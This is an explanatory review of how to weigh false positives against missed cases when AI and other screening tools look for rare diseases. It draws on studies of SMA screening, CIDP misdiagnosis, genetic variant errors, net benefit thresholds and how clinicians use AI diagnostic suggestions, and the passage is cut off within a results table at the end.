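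*Onasemnogene abeparvovec for presymptomatic infants with two copies of SMN2* (Strauss, Farrar and colleagues, 2022) reports on 14 such babies who received a single infusion of a gene therapy that supplies a working SMN gene. The babies had no symptoms when treated, and their median age was 21 days. The table compares them with untreated babies from an earlier study and with babies in two trials who received the same therapy after symptoms began.

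| | Babies | Sat unaided by 18 months | Walked unaided by 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Treatment after symptoms, US trial | 22 | 14 | 1 |
| Treatment after symptoms, European trial | 33 | 14 of 32 assessed | 1 |
| Treatment before symptoms | 14 | 14 | 9 |

(By a slightly different definition of walking, the last figure is ten. The European trial also used a shorter sitting test.)

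These babies were not randomly assigned to early or late treatment, and the therapy's maker, Novartis, sponsored the trial. The researchers also excluded babies who already had signs of SMA or weak nerve signals, who would probably have done worse. And since two copies of SMN2 predict type 1 in only 79% of cases, a few of the 14 might have had a milder disease anyway. But these problems seem too small to explain the difference between 9 of 14 babies walking and 2 of 55. Results with another drug, nusinersen, also support early treatment. *Systematic Review of Presymptomatic Treatment for Spinal Muscular Atrophy* reports that, of 15 babies with two copies who started nusinersen before symptoms appeared, 13 could walk unaided at the five-year follow-up.

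There is very little time to diagnose spinal muscular atrophy (SMA) before symptoms appear. *Newborn screening facilitates early theranostics and improved spinal muscular atrophy outcome* describes eight babies in Taiwan with two copies of the SMN2 gene, all of whom had symptoms within 62 days. *Early neurological signs in infants identified through neonatal screening for SMA* reports on 18 babies found by screening. The 11 with a normal early examination walked before 18 months, while the four with clear early signs had not walked after nearly three years.

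Without screening, children with spinal muscular atrophy usually start treatment later. In *Adaptive functioning in school-aged children with spinal muscular atrophy*, a 2026 study of 39 children, those identified by screening started treatment at a median age of 0.8 months, compared with 27 months for those referred because of symptoms. More of the referred children had three copies of SMN2, so their disease probably progressed more slowly, which would explain part of the gap.

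Screening for SMA also causes very few false alarms, because the test looks directly for the missing gene. *A Five-Year Review of Newborn Screening for Spinal Muscular Atrophy* (Wong, McIntyre and colleagues, 2024) reports that Utah screened 239,844 babies and found 13 with SMA, with one false positive and no known misses. Precision was therefore 93%, even though only about 1 in 18,000 of the babies had the disease.

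### False alarms in newborn screening

Other newborn tests are much less precise. Between September 2021 and March 2024, parts of England screened about 800,000 babies for severe combined immunodeficiency (SCID), a group of genetic disorders that leave a baby with almost no working immune system. Untreated, SCID can kill within a year. *Parental Views on the Psychosocial Impact of False-Positive Results Following Newborn Screening* (Holder, Musa and colleagues, 2026) reports that the test had a recall of 100% and a specificity of 99.94%, but a precision of only 2.11%. There were about 46 false alarms for every affected baby, or roughly 480 in all.

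The false alarm usually lasted about a day for babies at home. Staff phoned the parents, saw the baby at a hospital the next day and took a second blood sample, and the result normally came back within hours. Holder and colleagues interviewed 28 parents who had experienced this. One mother called it "one of the worst nights of our lives". Some parents later kept their babies away from shops and playgroups, and some compared their continuing distress to post-traumatic stress disorder. Many became less worried as their babies caught ordinary infections and recovered. All the parents interviewed were glad their child had been tested.

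Twenty-six of these parents completed questionnaires. Their anxiety was not significantly higher than the norm for new parents, but they rated their own health lower. A sample that small could easily miss a moderate effect, and parents with strong feelings about the experience may have been more likely to respond.

Larger comparisons differ on how long the distress lasts. *Psychosocial Impact of False-Positive Newborn Screening Results* (Chudleigh and Holder, 2024) reviewed 24 studies. In a Canadian study of cystic fibrosis screening, parents who had received a false positive had low anxiety and distress two months after the birth and a year later, with levels no different from other parents'. A French study found normal stress levels three months after a false positive. But Dutch parents reported more negative emotions than others at four months, and two American studies of metabolic screening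 found more parenting stress at six months. Good explanations may help, since parents in one of the cystic fibrosis studies were less likely to be anxious or depressed if they knew more about screening.

A false alarm may also change how parents see a healthy child. In *Psychological Effects of False-Positive Results in Expanded Newborn Screening in China* (Tu, He and colleagues, 2012), 21% of mothers whose babies had false-positive results said their child needed extra care, compared with 5% of mothers whose babies had normal results.

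Karaceper, Chakraborty and colleagues (2016), in *The health system impact of false positive newborn screening results*, identified 43 babies in Ontario with a false-positive result for MCADD, a metabolic disease that can be fatal during illness or fasting. In their first year, these babies saw doctors 42% more often than babies with normal results and had 2.3 times as many hospital stays, after adjustment for factors such as premature birth. There was no difference after the first year. Parents' anxiety may explain the extra visits, but the blood substances that the test measures may also be abnormal in babies who are unwell for other reasons, so some of the visits may have been necessary.

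An AI flag on a health record can do less harm than a phone call about a newborn, if someone checks the flag before contacting the patient. In the British pilot of MendelScan, two thirds of the flags went no further than a review by the study's doctors, so those patients presumably never knew they had been flagged.

Flags that do reach a specialist take time from other patients. *Diagnostic Process in Rare Diseases*, a study of 1,216 Spanish patients, found that waiting more than six months for a referral to a specialist contributed more to diagnostic delay than any other stage. The study did not examine false positives, but their effect on a full clinic is easy to estimate. Suppose a genetics clinic sees 20 new patients a week and diagnoses a third of them. If a system with a precision of 11% fills five of those places, five ordinary referrals will have to wait, and weekly diagnoses will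 fall from about 6.7 to about 5.5. False positives can therefore lengthen the delays the system was supposed to shorten, though using it could still be worthwhile if the flagged patients would otherwise never have reached a specialist.

### Wrong genetic diagnoses

A false genetic diagnosis can affect a whole family. In *Genetic Misdiagnoses and the Potential for Health Disparities*, Manrai, Funke and colleagues (2016) studied hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle that can cause sudden death. The condition affects about 1 in 500 people, too many to count as a rare disease in Europe, but laboratories interpret its variants the same way as those of rarer diseases.

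A public DNA collection contained 94 variants that researchers had linked to the disease. Manrai and colleagues noticed that five were far too common, especially among Black Americans, to be its cause. About 27% of Black Americans carried the most common one. Even if every Black American with the disease had this variant, fewer than 1% of those carriers would have the disease.

Manrai and colleagues then searched the records of a leading genetic-testing laboratory. Between 2005 and 2007, seven patients, all of African or unspecified ancestry, had received reports that wrongly classified one of two other variants among the five as "pathogenic" or "presumed pathogenic". The studies that first linked these two variants to the disease had compared patients with only 85 and 100 healthy people, and neither had explicitly included people of African ancestry. Manrai and colleagues calculated that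 a comparison group of 200 that included just 20 Black Americans would have had a 50% chance of exposing the error for the rarer variant.

Such an error can cause false positives and misses in the same family. Relatives who carry the harmless variant may needlessly have years of heart checks and give up sport, while those who don't carry it may stop having checks even though they could have inherited the real cause. A young athlete with a slightly thickened heart might receive an implanted defibrillator because of the report. Manrai and colleagues describe these as risks. They found the wrong reports, but the records didn't show what had happened to the families or whether anyone had contacted them again. Most of the patients also had a clinical diagnosis of the disease, so the reports were probably wrong about its cause rather than about whether they had it.

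Laboratories now have much better data. In *ClinVar and HGMD genomic variant classification accuracy has improved over time*, Sharo, Zou and colleagues (2023) checked two major variant databases against the DNA of 2,504 adults who were healthy enough to give consent. They looked for 48 metabolic disorders that usually appear in childhood, and expected to find fewer than one affected person. They found more than that using either database, but the number of false positives had fallen over six years. HGMD, which is commercial, still produced about a hundred times as many apparently affected people as ClinVar, which is public. With HGMD, errors were more likely for people of African ancestry, but this difference was no longer significant once the researchers removed common variants, as current guidelines recommend.

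AI systems can inherit the remaining errors. Sharo and colleagues point out that developers use these same databases to train many of the programs that predict whether a variant is harmful.

### Treatment for the wrong disease

Chronic inflammatory demyelinating polyneuropathy (CIDP) is a disease of the nerves in the limbs that causes weakness and loss of feeling. It affects 1.6 to 7 people in 100,000, and doctors treat it with drugs that act on the immune system. *Challenges in the diagnosis of chronic inflammatory demyelinating polyneuropathy* examined the records of American patients whom doctors had diagnosed with CIDP and treated for it. At least 49% did not have the disease, and only 11% clearly met the minimum diagnostic criteria. Because more than a third of the data were incomplete, the doctors' precision, meaning the share of these patients who truly had CIDP, could be well above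 11%, but it was at most 51%.

*Brazilian Academy of Neurology recommendations for diagnosis, management, and treatment* (2025) cites studies from Serbia, the United States and the Netherlands in which 32% to 52% of patients referred with a diagnosis of chronic inflammatory demyelinating polyneuropathy (CIDP) did not have it. Leprosy and hereditary transthyretin amyloidosis, in which an abnormal protein builds up in the nerves and other organs, are among the diseases that can produce similar results on nerve tests, and both have their own treatments.

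A patient with amyloidosis who is misdiagnosed with CIDP may be worse off than one with no diagnosis, because a doctor who thinks they know the answer has little reason to keep looking. According to *CIDP mimics*, a series of cases in which CIDP treatment had failed, such patients may get the right diagnosis and therapy late and be significantly disabled as a result. Counting a wrong diagnosis only as a false positive is therefore misleading when comparing two systems, because it may also do most of the harm of a missed diagnosis.

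Doctors also miss CIDP itself. In *The journey to diagnosis for patients with CIDP*, a 2026 international survey, 37% of 417 patients were first suspected of having a different condition. The median time from the first consultation to diagnosis was three months, but *Underdiagnosis and diagnostic delay in chronic inflammatory demyelinating polyneuropathy* cites a Dutch study in which 26% of patients waited more than a year.

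### What moves the balance

The number of false positives a clinician should accept to find one more patient depends on the disease. The next section uses this judgement to set a threshold, and the evidence so far suggests what should raise or lower it.

A missed diagnosis does the most harm when the diagnosis would have led to effective treatment. In the EURORDIS survey, 49% of respondents said their access to suitable care had improved after diagnosis. A diagnosis can still be valuable without treatment. For example, 59% said they better understood the likely course of the disease.

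A delayed diagnosis does less harm when the disease progresses slowly, and the speed can vary even within one disease. *Newborn screening for spinal muscular atrophy in Germany* reports that untreated children with two copies of the SMN2 gene died, while doctors chose "watchful waiting" for those with four or more.

A false flag that leads to a blood test does much less harm than one that leads to a biopsy. The test also has to be decisive, or it will turn false flags into false diagnoses. According to the Brazilian recommendations, for example, up to half of patients without CIDP may have slightly raised protein in their spinal fluid. If half of them do, finding slightly raised protein can at most double the odds of CIDP.

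When a disease is inherited, both errors can also harm relatives. Parents who learn of the disease late may already have had another affected child. A false diagnosis can lead to years of checks for healthy relatives. Even a false-positive screening result can have lasting effects on a family. In one early American study in Chudleigh and Holder's review, 8% of parents definitely changed their plans for having children after a false-positive screen for cystic fibrosis.

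SMA and CIDP are both rare and treatable, but they differ in most other ways.

| | SMA with two copies of SMN2 | CIDP |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of early treatment | Often the difference between walking and not walking | Less disability, with treatment most likely to work early |
| Time before serious harm | Weeks | Usually months or years |
| Next test | Blood test for a missing gene | Nerve tests, sometimes a spinal tap |
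| Relatives | Each sibling has a 1 in 4 risk | Little direct risk, as CIDP is not usually inherited |

For SMA, many false flags would be acceptable. If a system flagged 50 floppy babies and only one had the disease, 49 families would have a blood test and some very anxious days, and one child would start treatment sooner. That child would gain less than the babies in Strauss and colleagues' trial, because a system that works from symptoms can't find anyone before symptoms begin. A false diagnosis would be much more serious. The gene therapy temporarily raised liver enzymes in about nine in ten trial patients, and doctors have since reported four cases of acute liver failure. It therefore makes sense to test babies freely but treat them only if a second test confirms the missing gene.

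With CIDP, the same number of false flags could do real harm. Suppose a system flags 100 people, five of whom have the disease. If follow-up tests identify all five but wrongly confirm 10% of the other 95, doctors would treat 14 or 15 people for CIDP, and about two thirds of them would not have it. If doctors read the tests more strictly and the false positive rate fell to 1%, about one person would get a false diagnosis. Until follow-up is that reliable, an AI system might help more people by looking for patients who have probably been misdiagnosed with CIDP.

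## Choosing a threshold: how many false positives one found case is worth

A doctor who would test 50 floppy babies to find one with SMA is accepting 49 false positives for one found case. To be consistent, the doctor should test any baby whose risk of SMA is at least 1 in 50, so the decision threshold is 2%. Once someone has chosen a threshold, they can calculate whether a system with a recall of 78% and a precision of 11% would do more good than harm.

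### From harm and benefit to a probability

The physicians Pauker and Kassirer worked out how the threshold depends on the consequences of acting. *The threshold model revisited* describes their model as having four outcomes, since the patient may or may not have the disease and the doctor may or may not give treatment. Only two differences between these outcomes affect the decision. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* defines the benefit, B, as how much treatment improves the outcome for a patient with the disease. The harm, H, is how much treatment worsens the outcome for a person without the disease. The same reasoning works for smaller steps, such as a blood test or a second look at the records.

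If the probability of disease is p, acting brings the benefit with probability p and the harm with probability 1 − p. A doctor should therefore act when

p × B > (1 − p) × H

which is the same as

p > H / (H + B)

If finding a case does 9 times as much good as a false positive does harm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. If it does 32 times as much good, the threshold is 3%. Accuracy weights the two equally, which gives a threshold of 50%. The harm of missing a patient isn't counted separately because it is the loss of the benefit of finding them.

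A more effective treatment raises B and so lowers the threshold. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of people. The drug makes sense only for people whose risk is above 10%, because at 10% it prevents heart attacks in 1% of people and harms just as many. If it cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%. When the first good treatment for a rare disease appears, a system that used to raise too many false positives may become worth using, even if its recall and precision haven't changed.

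### The net benefit of the example system

Vickers and Elkin's *Decision curve analysis* (2006) applies this reasoning to a whole group of patients. It starts from the idea that the threshold at which a patient would choose treatment reveals how that patient weighs a false positive against a missed case. For N people and a threshold t, the formula is:

Net benefit = TP / N − (FP / N) × t / (1 − t)

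The last factor, H / B, is the harm of a false positive as a fraction of the good of finding a case. At a threshold of 3% it is 3/97, or about 1/32. The example system finds 78 patients among 10,000 people and raises 644 false positives, which together do as much harm as finding about 20 cases does good. Its net benefit is 78 − 20 = 58 per 10,000, the same as that of a system that finds 58 patients and raises no false positives.

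The table compares the system with testing everyone. Testing no one always has a net benefit of zero.

| Threshold | False positives that cancel one found case | Net benefit of the system, per 10,000 | Net benefit of testing everyone, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999 | +77 | +90 |
| 1% | 99 | +71 | 0 |
| 3% | 32 | +58 | −206 |
| 10% | 9 | +6 | −1,000 |
| 20% | 4 | −83 | −2,375 |

Using the system is better than testing no one if the threshold is below 10.8%, the system's precision. Above that, the average flagged person's risk is too low to justify testing. Testing everyone is better than using the system if the threshold is below about 0.24%, the share of unflagged people who have the disease (22 out of 9,278). A doctor who would test someone with a risk that low has no reason to leave out the unflagged people.

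These limits apply to a system that only answers yes or no. If a system gives probabilities, a clinic with a threshold of 20% can flag only the people above 20%. The system will then do no worse than testing no one if its probabilities are right, but it can do worse if they are wrong. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models, molecular markers* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) describes a British comparison of two models that predict heart disease. The older model, Framingham, had a net benefit of zero or less at one widely used threshold, while QRISK, built on British data, was useful.

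Net benefit also depends on prevalence. If the example system kept its recall and specificity but screened a population in which 1 in 2,000 people had the disease, it would find about 4 patients and produce 650 false positives per 10,000 people screened. At a 3% threshold, its net benefit would fall from +58 to −16.

A system can have a positive net benefit even with low recall. The tool in the earlier 1-in-50,000 example found only 0.76 of the 20 patients in a population of a million, with 34 false positives. Its net benefit per million people is +0.42 at a 1% threshold and −0.29 at a 3% threshold. The tool is therefore worth using only if finding one patient justifies about 45 unnecessary reviews.

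High recall doesn't guarantee that a test is useful. In a hypothetical example by Vickers and colleagues, 25 of 100 men with raised levels of a prostate protein have aggressive cancer, and doctors normally take a biopsy from all 100. A new blood marker finds 22 of the cancers, a recall of 88%, and spares 25 men an unnecessary biopsy. But at a threshold of 10%, its net benefit is 16.4 per 100 men, slightly below the 16.7 for taking a biopsy from everyone, because the three missed cancers outweigh the 25 avoided biopsies. At 20%, the marker has the higher net benefit, 9.5 compared with 6.3.

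The formula so far leaves out the burden of running the system. Software that searches existing records adds almost no burden, but a system that needs a genome test for every patient adds more. To include this burden, Vickers and colleagues ask how many people a doctor would test to find one case if the test were perfect. If the answer is 1,000, the formula subtracts a thousandth of a found case for each person tested, or 10 found cases per 10,000 people. The example system's net benefit would then be +48 at a 3% threshold and −4 at 10%.

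### Asking clinicians for a threshold

Doctors already use thresholds without calculating them. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two examples. Doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very likely, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be nearly certain of lung cancer before starting chemotherapy.

Vickers and colleagues recommend asking for a reasonable range of thresholds rather than one correct value, and give the example of a urologist deciding when to biopsy the prostate. The urologist would do no more than 10 biopsies to find one aggressive cancer, a risk threshold of 10%, but knows colleagues who would act at 6% or 7%. The urologist sees no sense in a biopsy below 5%, because that is roughly an average 70-year-old's risk and about 4% of biopsies cause an infection. Some older patients, or people who dislike medical procedures, might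 wait until the risk reached 15%, but hardly anyone would refuse a biopsy at 20%. The range is therefore 5% to 20%, and a model with the highest net benefit across that range is worth using whichever of these thresholds is right.

Real clinicians can differ more than that. For ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, the thresholds ranged from 5% to 40%. At 5%, a clinician would accept 19 unnecessary advanced operations for each malignant tumour treated, and at 40%, three unnecessary operations for every two malignant tumours treated. Van Calster and colleagues found that ADNEX had a higher net benefit than operating on everyone or no one across the whole range, so the disagreement did not affect the conclusion. But the advantage could be small. At 10%, the model's net benefit was 0.44, and their figures imply 0.43 for giving every woman advanced surgery.

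For rare diseases, the best-known standard for certainty also relied on professional opinion. The working group behind it, which included laboratory directors and clinicians, surveyed genetic-testing laboratories and held open meetings. It judged that "clinicians and patients" would tolerate a slightly higher chance of error than an earlier cancer guideline allowed. But a laboratory director's opinion is weak evidence of what patients would choose. The ADNEX range came from clinicians too, and in neither case were people with a rare disease asked how many false alarms they would have accepted for an earlier diagnosis.

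Asking clinicians to set the threshold is better than deriving it from a dataset. RareAlert's threshold came from the Youden index, which, as Van Calster and colleagues point out, implicitly places the threshold at the prevalence. In a collection where 24% of cases were rare, this means accepting about three false positives for each found case. If 5% had been rare, it would have meant accepting 19, although a missed diagnosis would have harmed each patient just as much.

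### The 3% and 90% standards

NICE, which writes guidance for the health service in England, recommends that GPs consider sending patients for urgent investigation when their symptoms mean at least a 3% chance of cancer. This means investigating up to about 32 people without cancer for each person with it. Few of the recommendations in NICE's previous guideline had corresponded to a risk below 5%. For the 2015 guideline, NICE wanted a lower threshold so that doctors would diagnose more cancers, and settled on 3% after considering the financial cost and clinical disadvantages. NICE's *Stakeholder consultation comments table* describes the choice as consensus-based and pragmatic.

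Genetic laboratories use a much higher figure. *Standards and Guidelines for the Interpretation of Sequence Variants* (Richards, Aziz and colleagues, 2015) recommends calling a variant "likely pathogenic" only if there is more than 90% certainty that it causes disease. The Boston researchers applied this standard to their AI system's leads. The earlier cancer guideline had required 95%. Richards and colleagues call their definition "arbitrary" and point out that there isn't enough data on most variants to calculate such a probability.

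It is hard to tell whether laboratories meet the standard. Harrison and Rehm's *Is ‘likely pathogenic’ really 90% likely?* looked at 36,808 "likely pathogenic" classifications in the public database ClinVar. Between 2016 and 2019, laboratories revised 796 of them, upgrading 625 to "pathogenic", moving 165 to "uncertain" and downgrading six to "benign" or "likely benign". Without the uncertain ones, 99.1% of the revised variants proved pathogenic. In a worst case, where most of the uncertain ones turn out to be harmless, the figure is 83.8%. But about 98% of the classifications had not changed, and the revised ones may not be typical.

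The standard is also changing. In *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification*, Biesecker, Harrison and colleagues describe a draft replacement that adds up points for and against each variant. An average of 26 reviewers classified each of 30 test variants as disease-causing, uncertain or harmless, and more than 90% agreed on 28 of the variants. This shows that reviewers apply the draft rules consistently, but they could still agree on a wrong classification.

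A false positive counts 1/32 as much as a found case at the 3% threshold for cancer referrals and nine times as much at the 90% threshold for reporting disease-causing variants, a nearly 300-fold difference. Both thresholds can be right because they apply to different stages. A cancer referral leads to a specialist appointment or a scan, which will usually show that the patient is healthy. After a laboratory reports a disease-causing variant, many clinicians stop looking for another explanation, and relatives may have tests or treatment because of the result. Requiring 90% certainty before a referral would leave most cancers undiagnosed until they were obvious, and reporting variants with a 3% chance of being harmful would give families many false diagnoses.

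A threshold is the lowest risk at which a doctor acts, whereas precision is the average risk among everyone flagged. ADNEX had a precision of 72% at a threshold of 10%, because most women above the threshold were far above it. A system with a precision of 3% might flag a few people at 20% risk and many at 1%, and most of the people it flags would then fall below NICE's 3% threshold. MendelScan's developers compare each algorithm's precision with that threshold, which is reasonable only if the people an algorithm flags have similar risks.

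### Adding a second test

A system with 11% precision can still contribute to a diagnosis that meets the 90% standard if a better test follows it. Suppose all 722 people flagged in the example have a second test with 90% recall and 99% specificity. It confirms 70 of the 78 patients and wrongly confirms about 6 of the 644 people without the disease. Precision rises from 11% to about 92%. Overall recall falls from 78% to 70% because the second test misses 8 of the patients the system flagged, and the 22 it didn't flag never get the second test.

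| | System alone | System, then second test | Second test for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second tests needed | 0 | 722 | 10,000 |
| Patients found | 78 | 70 | 90 |
| False positives | 644 | 6 | 99 |
| Precision | 11% | 92% | 48% |

Giving everyone the second test would find 20 more patients, but it would take 14 times as many tests, and about half of the positive results would be wrong.

Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) explains when a further test makes sense, using two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the "testing" threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. Between the two, the doctor should test and use the result to decide whether to treat.

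Suppose the second test in the example does no harm, and a doctor will treat only if the probability of disease is at least 90%. The test is then worth doing if the probability before the test is between about 9% and 99%. Below 9%, even a positive result would leave the probability under 90%, so the doctor would not treat either way. Flagged patients, at 10.8%, are just inside this range, but an average member of the group, at 1%, is well outside it, since a positive result would raise the probability only to 48%. The system's flag is weak evidence, but it raises the probability enough to make the second test useful.

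The 92% precision depends on the second test working as well on the flagged people as on anyone else. It may not, because the 644 false positives are people who resemble patients with the disease. If the test's specificity among them were 95%, it would wrongly confirm 32 of them, and precision would be 69%. A second test helps most when it measures something the system does not, as a genetic test does when the system searched for symptoms.

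NICE uses two stages of assessment for some cancers. According to its *January 2020 Surveillance of suspected cancer* (2020), certain mouth symptoms did not reach the 3% threshold by themselves, but the guideline's committee thought they could if someone with expertise assessed them first. NICE therefore sends these patients to a dentist. The committee accepted the risk of a short delay in return for fewer unnecessary hospital referrals.

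### When to favour recall and when to favour precision

The argument for recall is strongest when the next test is simple. NICE does not apply its 3% threshold to tests that GPs can easily arrange, such as blood tests and chest X-rays. The 2026 version of NICE's guideline *Suspected cancer* recommends a blood test called CA125 for women who persistently feel full too quickly, which can be a sign of ovarian cancer. Only women whose result is high enough for their age go on to an urgent ultrasound scan. *The impact of changing risk thresholds on the number of people* (Moore, Price and colleagues, 2021) uses a figure of about 7% for the share of CA125 tests that are positive. At that rate, most women need only the blood test.

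In the running example, suppose a lower threshold lets the system find 10 more patients but adds 1,500 false positives. The second test would confirm 9 of the 10, which works out to about 168 extra tests for each confirmed case. That would be well worth doing with a blood test that leads to an effective treatment, but hard to justify with a muscle biopsy.

Recall also matters more when early treatment makes a large difference. NICE recommends referring children and young people at risks below 3%, but doesn't give an exact threshold. Boardman-Pretty and colleagues generally put precision first, but they make an exception for FOP, a disease that turns muscle to bone, because they consider early diagnosis "crucial".

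Recall also matters more than precision when a specialist reads a ranked list, because ignoring a wrong name may take only a moment. DeepRare's average recall is 57.2% for the first name and 67.5% for the first five, so the other four names add 10.3 percentage points, or about 2.6 each. Reading them is worthwhile if finding one more correct disease justifies checking about 38 wrong names. A specialist who can dismiss most names at a glance would easily accept that, but a clinic that ordered a separate test for each name probably wouldn't.

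The argument for precision comes mainly from people who want to search whole populations. Boardman-Pretty and colleagues consider high specificity "necessary for an algorithm to be viable for deployment at scale". They also show why overall recall can be the wrong target. They designed their algorithm for DiGeorge syndrome to focus on patients without the most obvious malformations. Including the obvious cases would raise recall, but doctors have usually investigated those patients already, and the extra false positives could make the tool impractical.

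When reviewers are scarce, precision matters even if the next step is fairly safe. Moore and colleagues searched the 2016 records of 150,921 English patients aged 40 or over for signs of 11 cancers. At the 3% risk threshold, patients qualified for 5,682 urgent investigations per 100,000 people. Lowering the threshold to 2% would raise this by 8%, which they call "modest and manageable". At 1%, the number would more than double, to 12,932. Investigations for cancers of the oesophagus and stomach would rise from 140 to 3,342, because many common symptoms carry a risk between 1% and 2% and GPs have no simple test to narrow the group down. Moore and colleagues did not estimate how many lives a lower threshold would save, so their study does not establish whether the extra investigations would be worthwhile.

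### Objections to net benefit

Researchers can vary the number of false positives they would accept to find one case and see whether the conclusion changes. Vickers and colleagues give this reply to the most obvious objection, that nobody can set that number reliably. They accept that it is subjective, but also argue that nobody can use a model without some threshold. If a model gives a patient a 40% risk and no doctor can tell whether that is high or low, the prediction cannot guide a decision.

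This reply works well when the reasonable range is narrow or the result is clear, but it helps less when the range includes the threshold at which the answer changes. If clinicians' thresholds for the example system ran from 1% to 8%, all of them should use it, but if the thresholds ran from 5% to 20%, only some should. For unclear cases, Vickers and colleagues recommend a fuller decision analysis with separate estimates of each benefit, harm and cost, though few of these estimates exist for many rare diseases.

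A single exchange rate is especially crude for a system that looks for many diseases at once. Suppose that, of the 78 patients the example system finds, 20 have a treatable disease and 58 have diseases for which a diagnosis is worth a tenth as much. The 78 found cases are then worth as much as 25.8 treatable ones, and net benefit at a 3% threshold falls from +58 to about +6. A developer can show this difference by calculating net benefit separately for groups of diseases, each with its own threshold.

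Patients also differ in how much risk would lead them to want a test. *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* notes that patients and clinicians can have different thresholds, and Van Calster and colleagues add that the right weights may also depend on the health system. A parent who has already lost a child to a genetic disease may want a test at a risk that another parent would ignore. Vickers and colleagues answer that net benefit is a research tool for deciding whether a system is worth offering, so it only needs to cover the range of reasonable preferences. Individual patients can still make their own choice. That is harder with case-finding, because the software flags people before they have had a chance to say what they would want.

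Limited capacity is a more serious problem, because the basic formula assumes that every flagged person can have the next test. If a clinic is full, each flagged person takes somebody else's place, and the harm in the formula should include that person's loss. In the earlier example of a genetics clinic that diagnoses a third of its ordinary patients, a flagged person should get a place only if their probability of disease is at least a third, assuming a diagnosis is worth the same to everyone. People flagged by the example system have a probability of only 11%, which is far too low, but those whose probability rises to 92% after the second test should go to the front of the queue. Limited capacity can therefore justify a higher threshold than the medical harms alone would, and a health service could lower it again by hiring more specialists.

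Net benefit also assumes that doctors and patients act on the threshold they have chosen. Vickers and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't always happen. For example, an anxious doctor may recommend a biopsy even though the predicted risk is low. They suggest that researchers also study how a model changes doctors' decisions and what then happens to patients.

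## How clinicians' use of the output changes the error rates

Doctors can add errors when they depart from the agreed threshold. A busy doctor who ignores a correct flag, for instance, misses a case that the system caught. The precision and recall of a clinician using the system can therefore differ from those of the system alone.

### Accepting and rejecting flags

The example system flags 78 of the 100 patients with the disease and 644 people without it. The table shows what happens if clinicians review all 722 flags and follow up only the ones they think are correct.

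| What clinicians accept | Patients found | False positives | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every flag | 78 | 644 | 78% | 10.8% |
| 90% of true flags, 10% of false ones | 70 | 64 | 70% | 52% |
| 50% of true flags, 2% of false ones | 39 | 13 | 39% | 75% |
| Half of all flags, at random | 39 | 322 | 39% | 10.8% |

If clinicians accept all of the system's output, their error rates match the system's. If they reject most false flags and a few true ones, precision rises and recall falls. The last row could describe a clinic that is too busy to open half of its alerts. It misses half of the patients the system correctly flagged and gains no precision, because precision improves only when clinicians accept a larger share of true flags than of false ones.

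The calculation for a doctor's review is the same as for a second test, but seeing the system's flag may change how the doctor reads the record, whereas it would not change the result of a blood test. Doctors can also diagnose patients the system missed, so a doctor and a system together can have a higher recall than either alone.

### PhenoBrain and 50 specialists

The PhenoBrain paper, *A phenotype-based AI pipeline outperforms human experts in differentially diagnosing rare diseases*, reports a test on 75 hospital patients with 16 rare diseases, 15 patients from each of five departments. Ten specialists per department diagnosed the patients, first from their own knowledge and then with outside help.

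| | Recall@1 | Recall@3 |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists, unaided | 40.7% | 46.8% |
| Specialists with outside help | 44.7% | 51.1% |
| PhenoBrain | 49.3% | 61.3% |
| PhenoBrain combined with the helped specialists | 67.7% | 76.8% |

The combination did well because PhenoBrain and the specialists were good at different diseases. For kidney patients, PhenoBrain's recall@3 was 53%, compared with 28% for the assisted specialists. For heart patients, the specialists did better, with 58% to PhenoBrain's 40%. Precision rose too, from 20% for PhenoBrain's first three diagnoses to 26% for the first three on the combined list.

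However, no specialist saw PhenoBrain's suggestions. The developers simulated the collaboration by merging each specialist's list with PhenoBrain's and ranking the diseases again. This leaves out cases where a doctor abandons a correct diagnosis because of the AI's advice or dismisses a correct suggestion as far-fetched. The 76.8% is better read as what a specialist and PhenoBrain might achieve together if the specialist handled the advice well. The test also made PhenoBrain's task easier, since people prepared its symptom terms by hand and it chose only among the rare diseases relevant to each department. With all 9,260 diseases to choose from, its recall@3 was 58.7%. DeepRare's comparison with physicians also tested the AI and the doctors separately.

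### When doctors see the suggestions

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) reports a study in which 28 physicians at a hospital in Chengdu, China, each diagnosed five patients with rare blood diseases. They gave one answer unaided, a second after seeing ten suggestions from ChatGPT-o1, and a third after reading the model's reasoning.

The less experienced physicians improved significantly once they saw the list, while the blood specialists, who started from a higher level, did not. Seeing the reasoning as well brought no significant further improvement. The study had no comparison group that tried again without the list, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking again.

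When the list lacked the correct diagnosis, physicians' answers usually stayed the same or got worse. The odds of that outcome were 46 times as high as when the list included the diagnosis, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 6 to 5,868. The comparison also combines "no change" and "worse". The list hasn't harmed a doctor who was already wrong and stays wrong after seeing ten more wrong answers, so the odds ratio shows mainly that a list without the correct diagnosis doesn't help.

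Randomised experiments show more clearly whether AI helps or harms diagnosis, although those described here, from 2025 and 2026, did not focus on rare diseases. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients chosen to be hard to diagnose. In a randomly selected group of consultations, an assistant based on GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses. In the rest, it produced suggestions that the doctor could not see. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

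Doctors included the right diagnosis among their first three in 74.6% of cases with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The suggestions that were hidden from doctors make it possible to measure how often they would have agreed with the assistant anyway.

| Doctor's first diagnosis matched the assistant's | Suggestion hidden | Suggestion shown |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant was right | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) |
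| Assistant was wrong | 19 of 47 (40%) | 29 of 51 (57%) |

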